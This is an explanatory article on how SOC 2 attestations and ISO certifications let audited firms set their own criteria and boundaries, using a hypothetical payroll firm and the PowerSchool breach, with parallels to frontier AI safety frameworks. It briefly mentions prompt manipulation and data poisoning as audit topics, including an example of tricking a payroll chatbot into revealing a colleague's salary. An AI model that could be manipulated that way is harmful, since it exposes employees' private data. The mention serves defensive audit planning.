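# Certifying Organizations Against Criteria They Define Themselves in SOC 2 and ISO Audits, and What Carries Over to Frontier AI

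## What a SOC 2 report and an ISO certificate are

A SOC 2 report is a document in which a licensed US accounting firm gives its opinion on the controls a company uses to protect customers' data and keep its service running. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. An ISO certificate is a much shorter document in which an auditing firm confirms that an organization manages a subject, such as quality or information security, as a published standard requires. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes those standards.

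Companies buy both documents from private auditors, mostly to show to customers. The published requirements are general, and the audited company decides which controls to adopt, how much risk to accept and which parts of its business the auditor examines. The auditor then checks the company against rules that the company largely wrote.

### Why companies buy them

Demand for these reports comes from outsourcing. A company that hands a task to an outside supplier still answers for it to its board, customers and regulators, as Chris Halterman of Ernst & Young wrote in the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011). The company can sometimes check the supplier's work against its own records, but often it cannot. Halterman's example is a health care provider that sends patient data to an outside firm for analysis and has little ability to monitor how that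 firm protects privacy. The customer could send in its own auditors, but a supplier with hundreds of customers would then have to deal with hundreds of audit teams. The Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010) gives this as the reason suppliers hire one accountant and give every customer the same report.

A hypothetical firm sells payroll software. It has 200 staff and makes 2,000 production changes a year, meaning changes to the live software its customers use. It rents its computers from a cloud host, and an outside contractor handles customer support. Customers give the firm their employees' names, salaries and bank details, so before they sign a contract they want some evidence that it protects this data.

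Such a firm can hardly avoid buying a SOC 2 report. Lenny Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* describes the report as a standard item in vendor questionnaires and requests for proposals, and as the baseline expectation for anyone selling online software to large companies. Many firms want one simply because a contract with a business partner requires it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Firms buy ISO certificates for similar reasons, and ISO notes that certification is a legal or contractual requirement in some industries. The payroll firm may well need several documents. A customer's security team asks for a SOC 2 report, a customer abroad prefers an ISO certificate, and the accountants who audit the customers' books ask for a SOC 1 report, which covers controls that could affect those books.

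A SOC 2 report is restricted to named parties who know enough about the service to understand it, typically a customer's security or purchasing staff and sometimes a regulator. A supplier that wants something to post on its website can buy a SOC 3 report, which covers the same subjects in less detail and may circulate freely, as Accounting Today's *AICPA Publishes Attest Guidance for Auditing Service Outsourcers* explains. An ISO certificate is meant for anyone to read. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (published in an identical national edition as Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, 2017) is the rulebook for the firms that issue such certificates, and it lists interested parties ranging from the certified organization's customers to governments, consumers and the general public.

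### Requirement, control, evidence, assurance

A requirement is a general condition that the standard setter lays down. For SOC 2, the requirements are the trust services criteria issued by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. One criterion requires an organization to authorize, test and approve changes to its software, but doesn't specify who approves them or what counts as a test.

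A control is a rule, procedure or technical measure that an organization says it uses to meet a requirement. The payroll firm might require a second engineer to approve each change before release, and set up its software to block any release without that approval.

Evidence is what the auditor gathers to check whether the control exists and works. Here that could be the approval records for some of the year's 2,000 changes, an interview with the engineer in charge, and the release software's settings.

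Assurance is how confident a reader can be, given the evidence. Accountants performing a SOC 2 examination aim for what their standards call reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. The accountant must obtain enough appropriate evidence to support an opinion on whether the subject matter agrees with the criteria "in all material respects", according to the definition reproduced by CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms. The accountant can therefore give a favorable opinion despite small departures from the criteria. ISO audits also fall short of absolute assurance because they rest on samples. An auditor might, for example, read the records of only 25 of the payroll firm's 2,000 changes. For this reason, according to Standards Malaysia's text, an audit is "not a guarantee of 100 % conformity with requirements".

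### Attestation and certification

People speak of companies as "SOC 2 certified", but SOC 2 is an attestation, and the difference affects what a reader gets.

In an attestation, an accountant gives an opinion on written claims made by the client's management. Management first writes a system description, which covers the service and its controls. It then signs an assertion that the description is fair and that the controls would meet the trust services criteria if they operated as intended. In a type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on those two points as of one date. In a type 2 report, the assertion and the opinion also cover whether the controls worked throughout a period, and the report lists each test with its result. Management picks the type, the services and the period. When SOC 2 was new, Halterman wrote in the Journal of Accountancy that there was no generally accepted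 minimum period, and short periods are still used. For example, the type 2 report that the travel company ATPI (2025) obtained for its booking system covers three months, December 2024 through February 2025.

The resulting report is long and detailed, and it includes any exceptions, which are tests that a control failed. Readers have to work out whether those failures matter for the service they use. Judith Sherinsky of the AICPA argued in the Journal of Accountancy that such information is too lengthy and detailed for a certification to convey. She was writing about SOC 2's predecessor, but her point also applies to SOC 2. SOC 2 examiners avoid even the word "compliance".

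Certification is a yes-or-no decision. ISO defines it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The certificate identifies the organization and its sites, the standard, the activities it covers, the dates of validity and the issuing firm. It does not list what the auditors tested or what they found wrong. Those findings go into an audit report for the client, and the rules in Standards Malaysia's edition require the issuing firm to keep them confidential unless it told the client beforehand that it would publish them. If two sampled changes at the payroll firm lacked an approval, for example, a customer with its type 2 report could see that. A customer with only the ISO certificate would have to ask the payroll firm for the audit report, which it could refuse to share.

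### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

SOC 2 grew out of the misuse of an older standard. In 1992 the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards no. 70, or SAS 70, so that accountants could report on a supplier's controls where these affected its customers' financial statements. According to Zeltser, demand rose after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law on corporate financial reporting, and suppliers began to present their SAS 70 reports as proof of good security. SAS 70 was poorly suited to this because it had no fixed criteria for controls. The supplier chose which controls to put forward, and the auditor evaluated only those. Jay Heiser, a Gartner analyst, complained in Enterprise Systems Journal (2010) that many hosting and cloud companies were passing SAS 70 off as a certification, when it only set out how to prepare and format an auditor's report. By then the AICPA was replacing it. A new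 attestation standard, SSAE 16, took over the reports on financial controls, and in 2011 the AICPA launched three kinds of report under the SOC name: SOC 1 for financial controls, SOC 2 for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and SOC 3 as the public version. SOC 2 supplied the criteria that SAS 70 had lacked and required management to sign an assertion. As under SAS 70, the client still sets the boundary of the system and chooses the auditor.

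### The ISO standards and their three-year cycle

The ISO standards in question are management-system standards. They set out how an organization must manage a subject (with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and so on) and do not fix the results it must reach. Four of them matter here:

- ISO 9001 covers quality. More than a million organizations in 189 countries use it, by the count in ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*.
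- ISO 14001 covers an organization's effects on the environment.
- ISO 27001 covers information security. Its clients must justify their choice of controls in a document called the Statement of Applicability.
- ISO 42001, which dates from December 2023, covers the development, provision and use of AI systems.

It helps to check which edition a certificate names. ISO published a new ISO 14001 on 15 April 2026, as DNV reports, and a new ISO 9001 on 16 September. Global ACI (2026), the international association of the organizations that oversee certifiers, has allowed three years for the changeover to the new ISO 9001, so certificates against the 2015 edition will remain in use for some time.

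In every case the certificate applies to the management system. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the AI standard "does not certify products or services". Certified companies may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging. The audit also measures the company partly against criteria it sets itself. Under the rules in Standards Malaysia's edition, the audit criteria must include the company's own processes and documentation as well as the standard's requirements, and one aim of certification is to show that the company can consistently achieve "its stated policy and objectives". If the company sets modest objectives, the certificate attests that it achieves those consistently.

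Certification runs in three-year cycles, and the initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the client's documentation and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. They also check that the client is planning and carrying out its own internal audits and management reviews. In stage 2, they go on site to check whether people follow the management system and whether it works. An unmet requirement is a nonconformity, and it counts as major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results.

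People at the auditors' firm who did not take part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. They may grant it once the client has closed any major nonconformities and planned how to correct the minor ones. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by a US accreditation body, the client has to repeat stage 2 if the certifier cannot verify within six months of its end that a major nonconformity has been corrected.

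After that, the organization has a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year and a recertification audit in the third year. Suppose the payroll firm gains an ISO 27001 certificate in March 2027. Its first surveillance audit must take place by March 2028, and a second follows about a year later. The recertification audit must take place before the certificate expires in March 2030. SOC 2 has no such cycle. The report describes a period that has ended, and customers generally expect a new report every year.

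### The parties

ISO writes standards but does not audit anyone, and it states that no company can be "certified by ISO". Auditing firms called certification bodies issue the certificates. An accreditation body, usually a national one, can check that a certification body is competent and impartial, but ISO lets each certification body decide whether to seek accreditation. For SOC 2, the AICPA sets the standards. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* explains that the AICPA can act against members who violate them and refers other cases to the state boards of accountancy, the government agencies that license accountants. Accounting firms also inspect one another's work through peer review.

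| Role | SOC 2 | ISO certification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setter | AICPA | ISO |
| Client | The supplier, such as the payroll firm | Any organization that wants a certificate |
| Auditor | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body |
| Auditor's supervisor | State boards of accountancy; the AICPA, partly through peer review | An accreditation body, if the certification body is accredited |
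| Reader | Customers and other named parties | Anyone |

The client chooses and pays the auditor. The reader, who stands to lose most from a careless audit, usually has no contract with the auditor. A company can appear in more than one row. The payroll firm is the client in its own audit and a reader of its cloud host's SOC 2 report. The safety of its customers' data depends partly on that host.

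### Safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in a position much like the payroll firm's. Several have published a safety framework, a plan for judging and limiting severe risks from their models, such as help with building biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. In a typical framework, the developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, sets the level at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and describes those safeguards. An outside auditor could carry out a compliance review to check whether the developer ran the tests and applied the safeguards as promised. But the developer has more freedom than the payroll firm, which chooses its controls under criteria that the AICPA wrote. The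 developer largely sets its own risk thresholds too, so it could follow its framework exactly with a threshold that is far too high.

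## Writing the criteria and deciding what the client may choose

A SOC 2 examination uses four layers of text. The AICPA writes the trust services criteria, which bind every client, and the points of focus, which are suggestions listed under each criterion. The client writes its commitments to customers and the controls it uses to keep them. ISO 27001 divides the work differently but leaves the client about as much freedom.

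### From criterion to control in SOC 2

Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists 61 criteria. Thirty-three are common criteria that apply to every report, and a report on security alone needs no others. Seventeen of the 33 come from a general framework for running a company and cover matters such as the board's independence from management. The rest concern access to systems, daily operations, software changes and suppliers. A client chooses which subjects its report covers, but it usually has to address every criterion under them. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) makes an exception for criteria that don't apply. For example, a company that collects no personal information directly from individuals can skip the criterion on collecting it.

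Points of focus are more specific, but they are only guidance. A client may adapt them or consider other features of its business instead, and nobody has to assess whether the client addresses each one. Under the AICPA's guide, as summarized in Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the client and the auditor determine whether the client's controls materially meet the criteria. The AICPA can also revise the points of focus without changing the criteria, as it did in 2022 to cover newer technological threats and privacy issues, according to EY (2022).

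Many of the criteria refer to the client's own commitments through the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, these objectives are the client's commitments to customers and its system requirements. Commitments are what management has declared to customers in contracts, service level agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice. System requirements describe how the system must function to keep those commitments and to comply with relevant laws and industry guidelines. For example, one criterion requires the client to restrict physical access to its facilities to authorized people "to meet the entity's objectives", so the auditor judges whether the locks and badges are good enough for what this client has promised.

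According to the AICPA text, the availability objective "does not, in itself, set a minimum acceptable performance level". The payroll firm could promise 99.9% uptime, which allows about nine hours of downtime a year, or 95%, which allows about 18 days and is easier to keep. Either promise can lead to a favorable opinion if the firm's controls suit it. A customer who reads only the opinion will not learn which promise the firm made.

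The controls come last. The relevant criterion requires a client to choose activities that reduce its risks "to acceptable levels" but does not specify those levels. The client can't ignore the law or its own contracts, and the auditor has to agree that the controls are suitable, but the AICPA does not list controls that every client must have.

The auditor's opinion refers to the client's own commitments. One example is the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The auditor examined whether the design of METR's controls gave reasonable assurance, as of August 1, 2025, that "METR's service commitments and system requirements would be achieved" under the security criteria. A reader has to look up what METR committed to in order to know how much security that means.

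Attempts to map the criteria to specific controls show how much the criteria leave open to interpretation. The AICPA has mapped its criteria to a large US government catalogue of security controls, listing 385 pairs of a criterion and a related control. Open Security Architecture made its own mapping by having AI models rate each criterion three times and keeping the controls that at least two ratings named. Its mapping includes only 135 of the AICPA's 385 pairs. Much of the gap may come from method, because the AICPA listed every related control. Still, someone looking up which controls a criterion calls for will find very different ones in the two mappings.

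### Two versions of one control

One access criterion requires a client to grant, change and remove people's access according to their roles. The client must consider least privilege (nobody has more access than their job needs) and segregation of duties (nobody controls every step of a sensitive task). A point of focus in the 2020 text suggests reviewing access "on a periodic basis", but neither it nor the criterion sets an interval.

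The payroll firm already has a procedure for closing the accounts of people who leave. It needs a review to catch the accounts that this procedure misses, and it could write the control in either of these ways:

- **Strict:** In the first week of each quarter, the security lead exports a list of every account that can read payroll data, including the support contractor's accounts. Each person's manager confirms or withdraws the access within five working days. An engineer removes withdrawn access within one working day, and the firm keeps the list, the decisions and the removal records.
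- **Loose:** Each December, the IT manager reviews access to the payroll database and removes access that is no longer appropriate.

Suppose an employee of the support contractor leaves on January 10 and the contractor forgets to tell the payroll firm. Under the strict control, the firm finds the former employee's account in early April, after about three months. Under the loose one, the account stays open for about eleven months. It may stay open longer, because an IT manager reading a list of names may not know who has left another company.

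Both controls can satisfy the criterion. An auditor could accept the loose one if the firm has promised its customers only "reasonable" security, its risk assessment rates stale accounts as a small risk, and its other access controls look sound. The auditor should reject it if the firm's contracts promise quarterly reviews, and might reject it if the contractor replaces half its staff every year. Because the outcome depends partly on the auditor's judgment, another auditor could well decide differently.

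The strict control is also riskier for the firm. A type 2 report lists every failed test, and a control with more deadlines has more chances to fail. If the managers have a 10% chance of finishing any one review late, and the auditor checks all four reviews in the year, the chance of at least one exception is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The loose control has no deadline within December to miss. So the better control may well lead to a worse-looking report, and a firm that understands this has a reason to write its controls loosely.

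A customer can spot the difference by reading the control before the test result. A well-written control specifies which accounts it covers, how often the review happens, who decides, how quickly someone acts on the decision and what record remains. "Periodically", "in a timely manner" and "as appropriate" usually mean the client has kept those choices for itself. The customer can then ask how often the client actually does the review, or write an interval into the contract. Once the client agrees to that interval, it becomes one of the commitments the client's controls have to meet.

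### The risk threshold and the Statement of Applicability in ISO 27001

ISO/IEC 27001:2022, the current edition of ISO 27001, requires the client to set its own explicit criteria for accepting risk before it assesses its risks. The client then identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each event would be, and compares the results with its criteria. For the risks it does not accept, it decides how to treat them and which controls it needs.

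The payroll firm might score each risk's likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The risk that a former contractor reads salary data might get a 3 for likelihood and a 4 for harm, for a score of 12. The firm has to treat this risk, perhaps with the quarterly access review, if it accepts scores only up to 9, but it can leave the risk alone if it accepts scores up to 12. It could also keep the threshold at 9 and avoid treating the risk by lowering the likelihood rating to 2, which makes the score 8.

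The standard gives an auditor some grounds to object. The firm's method must produce consistent and comparable results, so an auditor can ask why it scored two similar risks differently. The firm must also take account of its legal and contractual obligations, and the people it has made responsible for each risk must approve whatever risk remains. But the standard sets no maximum score. An auditor who would have chosen 9 cannot record a nonconformity just because the firm chose 12.

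After choosing its controls, the firm compares them with Annex A, a list of 93 controls at the back of the standard, to check for anything it has overlooked. The list has 37 organizational controls, 8 on people, 14 physical and 34 technological. The firm doesn't have to adopt all 93, and it may design its own controls or take them from elsewhere.

The firm records the outcome in its Statement of Applicability, where it lists the controls it found necessary, explains why it included them, states whether they are in place, and justifies leaving out any Annex A controls. A firm that writes all its software in-house can safely omit the control on outsourced development. An omission is more worrying when it concerns something the firm plainly does. The payroll firm, for example, would struggle to justify leaving out the controls on suppliers, because it depends on a cloud host and a support contractor.

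Even an adopted Annex A control may let the organization decide the details. The control on access rights requires the organization to grant, review, change and remove access in line with its own access policy, so an annual review passes if the policy requires only annual reviews. A customer who receives an ISO 27001 certificate should therefore ask for the Statement of Applicability, the firm's criteria for accepting risk and the policies behind the controls that matter most to the customer, since the certificate contains none of these. ISO 42001 uses a Statement of Applicability in the same way for AI.

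### Whether the client's own rules are suitable criteria

Accountants have a test for the yardstick they measure against. The attestation standards require criteria to be available to the report's readers and to have four attributes, which the AICPA sets out as follows:

- **Relevance:** the criteria bear on the subject matter.
- **Objectivity:** they are free from bias.
- **Measurability:** they allow reasonably consistent measurements, whether in numbers or in words.
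- **Completeness:** they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of the intended readers.

The trust services criteria pass partly because of who wrote them. Under the attestation standards, criteria are suitable by definition if they come from a body that the AICPA's governing council has designated for the purpose, and the committee behind the trust services criteria is one. The committee also put the criteria out for public comment. (The attestation standards are themselves under revision. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board voted to seek comment on changes to them in early 2026, as Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*, reported.)

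The client's controls do not formally have to pass this test, because they are what the auditor measures. In practice, the auditor also measures against them. When an auditor tests whether the payroll firm carried out its access reviews, the firm's own wording determines what counts as a failure. The firm's commitments play a similar role within the criteria. It therefore makes sense to ask how well client-written rules would meet the test.

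Relevance is rarely a problem, since a control on access bears on security. Measurability depends on how the criteria are worded. Two auditors with the same records would agree on whether managers answered within five working days, but they might disagree on whether access was still "appropriate". Objectivity is doubtful in every case, because the firm benefits from choosing rules it knows it can pass.

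Completeness is the hardest to meet. A customer deciding whether to hand over bank details would want to know that a former contractor's account can stay open for eleven months. The trust services criteria ensure that the firm has some control over access, but ensuring that the control is strong enough for this customer depends on the auditor's judgment of its design. In a SOC 1 examination, the auditor must also determine whether the client's stated control objectives are reasonable in the circumstances. An audit scheme that lets clients write their own objectives could include the same duty, but it would then have to define "reasonable".

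### A scheme that fixes the details

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, removes most of these choices. A council founded by the major card networks writes it for companies that store, process or transmit payment card data. The current version, 4.0.1, requires a company to review all user accounts and their privileges, including those of outside vendors, at least once every six months, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. Companies must also disable inactive accounts within 90 days and install critical security updates within a month. If PCI DSS applied to the payroll firm, the firm's strict access review would pass and its loose one would fail, regardless of what the firm had promised its customers.

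| Decision | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects to cover | AICPA, for the categories the client picks | ISO | The card industry's council |
| How much risk is acceptable | Client, within its commitments and the law | Client, within its obligations | Mostly the council, through detailed rules |
| Which controls to use | Client, if the auditor finds them suitable | Client, after a comparison with Annex A | Mostly the council |
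| How often to review user access | Client | Client | At least every six months |

Fixed rules make results comparable. Two companies that pass PCI DSS have both reviewed their user accounts within six months, whereas two favorable SOC 2 opinions may rest on very different reviews. The council can set fixed rules because the companies it covers share the narrow problem of protecting the same kind of data from thieves who want it for the same reason.

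Even so, the council has found it needs some flexibility. Since version 4.0, published in 2022, a company can use a "customized approach" for many requirements. It designs its own control to meet the stated objective, documents the control and analyzes the risk, and the assessor then devises tests for it. Companies can also use their own risk analysis to decide how often to do some tasks, such as reviewing the accounts that software uses to log in to other software. But PCI DSS makes a company justify departing from a published default, which a SOC 2 client usually doesn't have.

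### The case for letting clients choose

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave the best-known defense of this kind of flexibility in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They distinguish three points at which a regulator can step in. The regulator can dictate the technology or procedure companies use, as PCI DSS mostly does. It can set a result companies must reach, such as a limit on emissions, and let them choose how. Or it can require companies to plan, by studying their own risks and writing rules to control them. Coglianese and Lazer call this last approach management-based regulation, and their examples include food safety, industrial accidents and toxic chemicals.

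Their argument depends on how alike companies are and how easily results can be measured. If companies are much alike, a regulator can require one technology that suits them all. If results are easy to measure, it can set a target. Planning requirements make sense when companies differ too much for a single procedure and results are too hard or costly to measure. In that case, a company knows far more than the regulator about where its dangers lie and which remedies are cheap. Its staff may also be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves.

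Information security fits both conditions fairly well. A payroll firm, a hospital's data analyst and a cloud host need different controls. Results are also hard to measure, because a year without a known breach may mean good security, good luck or a breach that nobody noticed. But Coglianese and Lazer had in mind a government that requires the planning and can punish companies that neglect it. In SOC 2 and ISO audits, most of that pressure has to come from customers.

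The drawback of flexibility is that a client can simply write down what it already does. If the payroll firm's IT manager already glances at the access list each December, a consultant can turn the habit into a control, the auditor can confirm that it happened, and the firm can receive a favorable report without changing anything. The accounting scholar Michael Power made a broader version of this criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997), arguing that auditors increasingly examine an organization's systems of control instead of its work, and that organizations respond by making themselves easy to audit.

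One of several replies from defenders is that the published requirements force a client to cover subjects it would rather ignore. A firm that has never reviewed who has access to its systems, or never planned for a security incident, has to start. This is true, and it answers the complaint for a firm with no control, but it does little about a firm with a weak one.

Another reply is that writing down an existing habit has value, provided the habit is good. If the firm's engineers already approve one another's changes, a written control lets the auditor test whether they do, and the firm will find out if people start skipping approvals.

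Customers can also demand stricter controls. A SOC 2 report lists the client's controls, so a large customer can see that a review is annual and insist on a quarterly one. Small customers have less leverage, and the employees whose salaries and bank details are at stake usually have none, because they don't sign the contract and probably never see the report.

Some evidence suggests that required planning can change behavior even when companies write the plans. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) studied laws in 14 US states that required manufacturing plants to plan how to prevent pollution, and found that plants under those laws cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did. But these were state laws, and the plants also had to report their releases publicly, so outsiders could track them, whereas a SOC 2 client publishes no comparable figure for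 its security.

The objection therefore seems right about the strength of controls but mostly wrong about their coverage. A standard setter could address much of the objection by borrowing the idea of a default from PCI DSS. For instance, the AICPA could suggest a quarterly access review and require any client that does less to explain why to readers in its report. Clients with unusual systems could still depart from the default.

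### The AICPA's 2026 draft

The AICPA is rewriting its criteria. In a release dated October 28, 2026, which Targeted News Service carried, it asked for comments on a draft by January 15, 2027. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that if the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, and that clients may adopt them earlier.

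The draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop some that are no longer needed, add requirements where the AICPA sees gaps, and make the wording more consistent. The existing criteria refer vaguely to "the entity's objectives" because they have to serve several kinds of examination, including one for manufacturers' supply chains. In an announcement for a training session, KPMG said it expected the update to bring criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3. Such criteria could refer directly to a client's commitments to its customers, which would make it easier for readers to see what the auditor had measured against.

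The draft also adds points of focus on AI. Umesh lists these subjects:

- AI governance
- monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation, in which someone feeds a model instructions that make it misbehave
- data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data a model learns from
- disclosure of AI-generated outputs
- management of training data
- risks from automated decisions

These are points of focus, so they will probably be no more binding on clients than the existing ones. Suppose the payroll firm uses an AI model to answer employees' questions about their pay. The new text would prompt the firm and its auditor to consider whether someone could trick the model into revealing a colleague's salary. If the AICPA keeps its current approach, the firm would still decide how often to test for this and how many successful attempts to tolerate.

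In November 2026 the AICPA also proposed changes to the separate criteria for the system description, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). Customers will probably keep receiving reports under the 2017 criteria well into 2028, so anyone comparing two suppliers should check which criteria each auditor used.

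## Drawing the boundary of the audit

An access review at the payroll firm helps a customer only if it covers the system that holds the customer's data, and an audit of that review helps only if it covers the same system. The firm, as the audit client, has considerable influence over what both cover. In a SOC 2 examination, the client chooses the service, the categories, the sites, the dates and how the examination treats suppliers. It has similar choices in ISO certification.

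### Five choices in one report

ANS is a cloud company with its head office in Manchester, England. ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) shows how one client made each choice:

| Choice | What ANS chose | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Its Managed Service Solution | The group's other services |
| Categories | Security | Availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy |
| Sites | Facilities in Manchester | Any of its five sites that are elsewhere |
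| Dates | August 1, 2024 to July 31, 2025 | Everything before and after |
| Suppliers | Microsoft Azure carved out | Azure's controls over the hosting |

The choice of service matters because one company name can cover several businesses. About 250 of ANS's 702 employees work in managed services, and the group grew through a merger and several acquisitions. Suppose the payroll firm buys a small time-tracking company and sells its product under the payroll brand. Customers see one supplier and perhaps one log-in page, but the auditor does not test the time-tracking product until the firm adds it to the system description.

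The categories determine which kinds of failure the auditor looks for. Beyond the 33 common criteria, availability adds 3, confidentiality 2, processing integrity 5 and privacy 18. The payroll firm's customers need it to pay the right amounts on the right day. That depends mostly on processing integrity and availability, so a report on security alone would miss much of what they care about. Readers can easily overlook which categories a report covers. For example, ANS's system description mentions backups, spare hardware and capacity monitoring, which all sound like availability, but the auditor's opinion covers only security.

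Leaving a site out of the audit excludes the work done there as well as its locks and badges. If the payroll firm has a second office where engineers can also release software, the auditor may never see how those engineers work.

### Dates and gap letters

A type 2 report is already out of date when it arrives. ANS's period ended on July 31, 2025, and its auditor signed the report on October 13, 74 days later. If a customer relies on that report until a new one appears the following October, the latest evidence they have will by then be more than 14 months old.

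Suppliers use a gap letter, also called a bridge letter, to cover the time since the last audit period ended. In it, management states that it knows of no material changes to its controls since then, or describes them. These letters usually cover about three months. The auditor doesn't sign the letter or test anything in it, so the customer has only the supplier's word. The letter has some value because a false written statement could hurt the supplier in a contract dispute, but it doesn't replace an examination.

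A client can also leave gaps between audit periods on purpose. The payroll firm's first type 2 report might cover January through June 2027 and its second January through June 2028. No auditor would then test the second half of 2027. If the firm moved to a new cloud host that September and gave half its engineers emergency access to payroll data, neither report would cover the move. Zeltser warns that software companies have an incentive to time their periods to avoid stretches they know went badly. Customers can prevent this by requiring in the contract that each period start the day after the last one ended.

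### Suppliers and customers

In SOC 2, a subservice organization is a supplier whose controls the client needs, alongside its own, to keep its commitments. A cloud host nearly always qualifies. Other cases are less clear, and *What's New With SOC 2*, by the accounting firm KSM, calls the wording of the test "very subjective". A client that classes its support contractor as an ordinary vendor may not have to mention the contractor in the report.

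Management may choose between two methods for each subservice organization, according to a comparison posted by the US Department of Labor (2022). Under the carve-out method, the report names the supplier and lists the types of controls the client assumes the supplier has, but the auditor doesn't test them. Under the inclusive method, the system description covers the supplier's relevant controls, and the auditor tests them along with the client's. The supplier's management must also sign its own assertion and give the client's auditor access. A sister company or a small contractor might agree to that, but a cloud host with thousands of customers has little reason to.

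A carve-out can exclude a large part of the system from the audit. ANS's report lists only Azure as primary infrastructure. The auditor writes that the examination did not include Azure's services, and that ANS's controls achieved its commitments if the controls assumed at Azure also worked. To learn whether they did, a customer needs Azure's own report, which may carve out Azure's suppliers.

The auditor's opinion also depends on customers doing their part. A SOC 2 report lists complementary user entity controls, which are the things the supplier assumes its customers do. The payroll firm might assume that customers tell it when an HR manager leaves and check the totals before they approve a pay run. This is sensible, since only the customer knows who works there and roughly what the payroll should come to. But the auditor doesn't check whether any customer does these things, and a customer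 who never reads the list may not know what the supplier expects.

The AICPA offers an examination without carve-outs, called SOC for Cybersecurity. The AICPA told the California Privacy Protection Agency that the report covers an organization's enterprise-wide program for managing cybersecurity risk. According to the Department of Labor comparison, management must describe all the controls in that program, including those that third parties run. Because the report covers the whole organization, customers learn less from it about the one service they buy.

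### A log-in that nobody tests

The payroll firm carves out both its cloud host and its support contractor. The contractor's staff log in to a support console, which the firm wrote and runs on the host's computers, and from there they can open any customer's payroll records. All three companies have a type 2 report with a favorable opinion and no exceptions. Each report contains an assumption about log-ins:

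- **The cloud host** assumes that its customers control who logs in to the software they run on its computers.
- **The payroll firm** assumes that the contractor makes its staff use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, on top of the password).
- **The contractor** assumes that its clients set the log-in rules for any client system its staff use.

So the host relies on the payroll firm, while the payroll firm and the contractor rely on each other. If the console accepts a password alone, no test in any of the three reports will fail. A thief who steals one support worker's password could then read everyone's salary and bank details. The firm's access review wouldn't help, because the account belongs to someone who is supposed to have it.

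The payroll firm's auditor ought to notice this, because the console is the firm's own software. The access criteria therefore apply to it, and the firm can't carve out its own log-in page. The criteria also require the firm to manage the risks its suppliers create, which should include reading the contractor's report and comparing the two sets of assumptions. But an auditor in a hurry might accept proof that the firm obtained the report as sufficient.

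The firm can find such gaps by listing every control that one company expects another to perform, who actually performs it, and which auditor tested it. Any control that no auditor tested needs attention. Here the firm can simply build multi-factor authentication into the console, which puts the control inside the firm's audit boundary, where its own auditor can test it.

### The scope line on an ISO certificate

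An ISO certificate usually states its scope in a sentence or two. The payroll firm could apply for an ISO 27001 certificate with either of these lines:

- **Wide:** Development, operation and support of the online payroll service.
- **Narrow:** Management of information technology at the head office.

Both certificates name the same firm and standard. For the narrow one, the auditors might check laptops and the office network but never the live payroll software.

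ISO 27001 limits how the client can draw the boundary. The client can't drop any of the standard's requirements except Annex A controls. When setting the boundary, it must consider how its activities depend on those of other organizations, and it must write the boundary down. Under the rules for certification bodies, the scope on a certificate must not be misleading or ambiguous. But a narrow scope can still be clear, and the standard doesn't require the client to include the product its customers buy.

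The certificate is valid for three years, but the auditors visit only about once a year, so its coverage is less continuous than it may appear. ISO 27001 has no formal carve-out for outside services. The firm has to control the ones that matter to its security, and the auditors check how it does so, but they don't normally audit the cloud host. The certificate doesn't identify the suppliers the firm depends on.

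### What PowerSchool's auditors covered

PowerSchool sells software that schools use to keep student records. In December 2024 an intruder copied records of current and former students, parents and staff, including those of about 3.86 million people in Ontario. Outsiders seldom learn whether a breached system was inside an audit's boundary, because the audit reports are confidential. But the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario read PowerSchool's audit reports, and its *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025) describes what they covered.

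The intruder used the log-in of a subcontractor who did technical support for PowerSchool. It opened PowerSource, the company's support portal, and the portal led to the schools' record systems. The record software had multi-factor authentication, but PowerSchool's own users could enter the portal without it. Outside firms had carried out three checks in the year and a half before the theft:

| Check | Period | Record software | Support portal |
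|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 type 2 examination | July 1, 2023 to June 30, 2024 | Examined | Not among the systems examined |
| Penetration test (a simulated attack) | April 30 to June 25, 2024 | Tested | Not included |
| ISO 27001 surveillance audit | June 10 to 21, 2024 | Apparently in scope | Apparently in scope |

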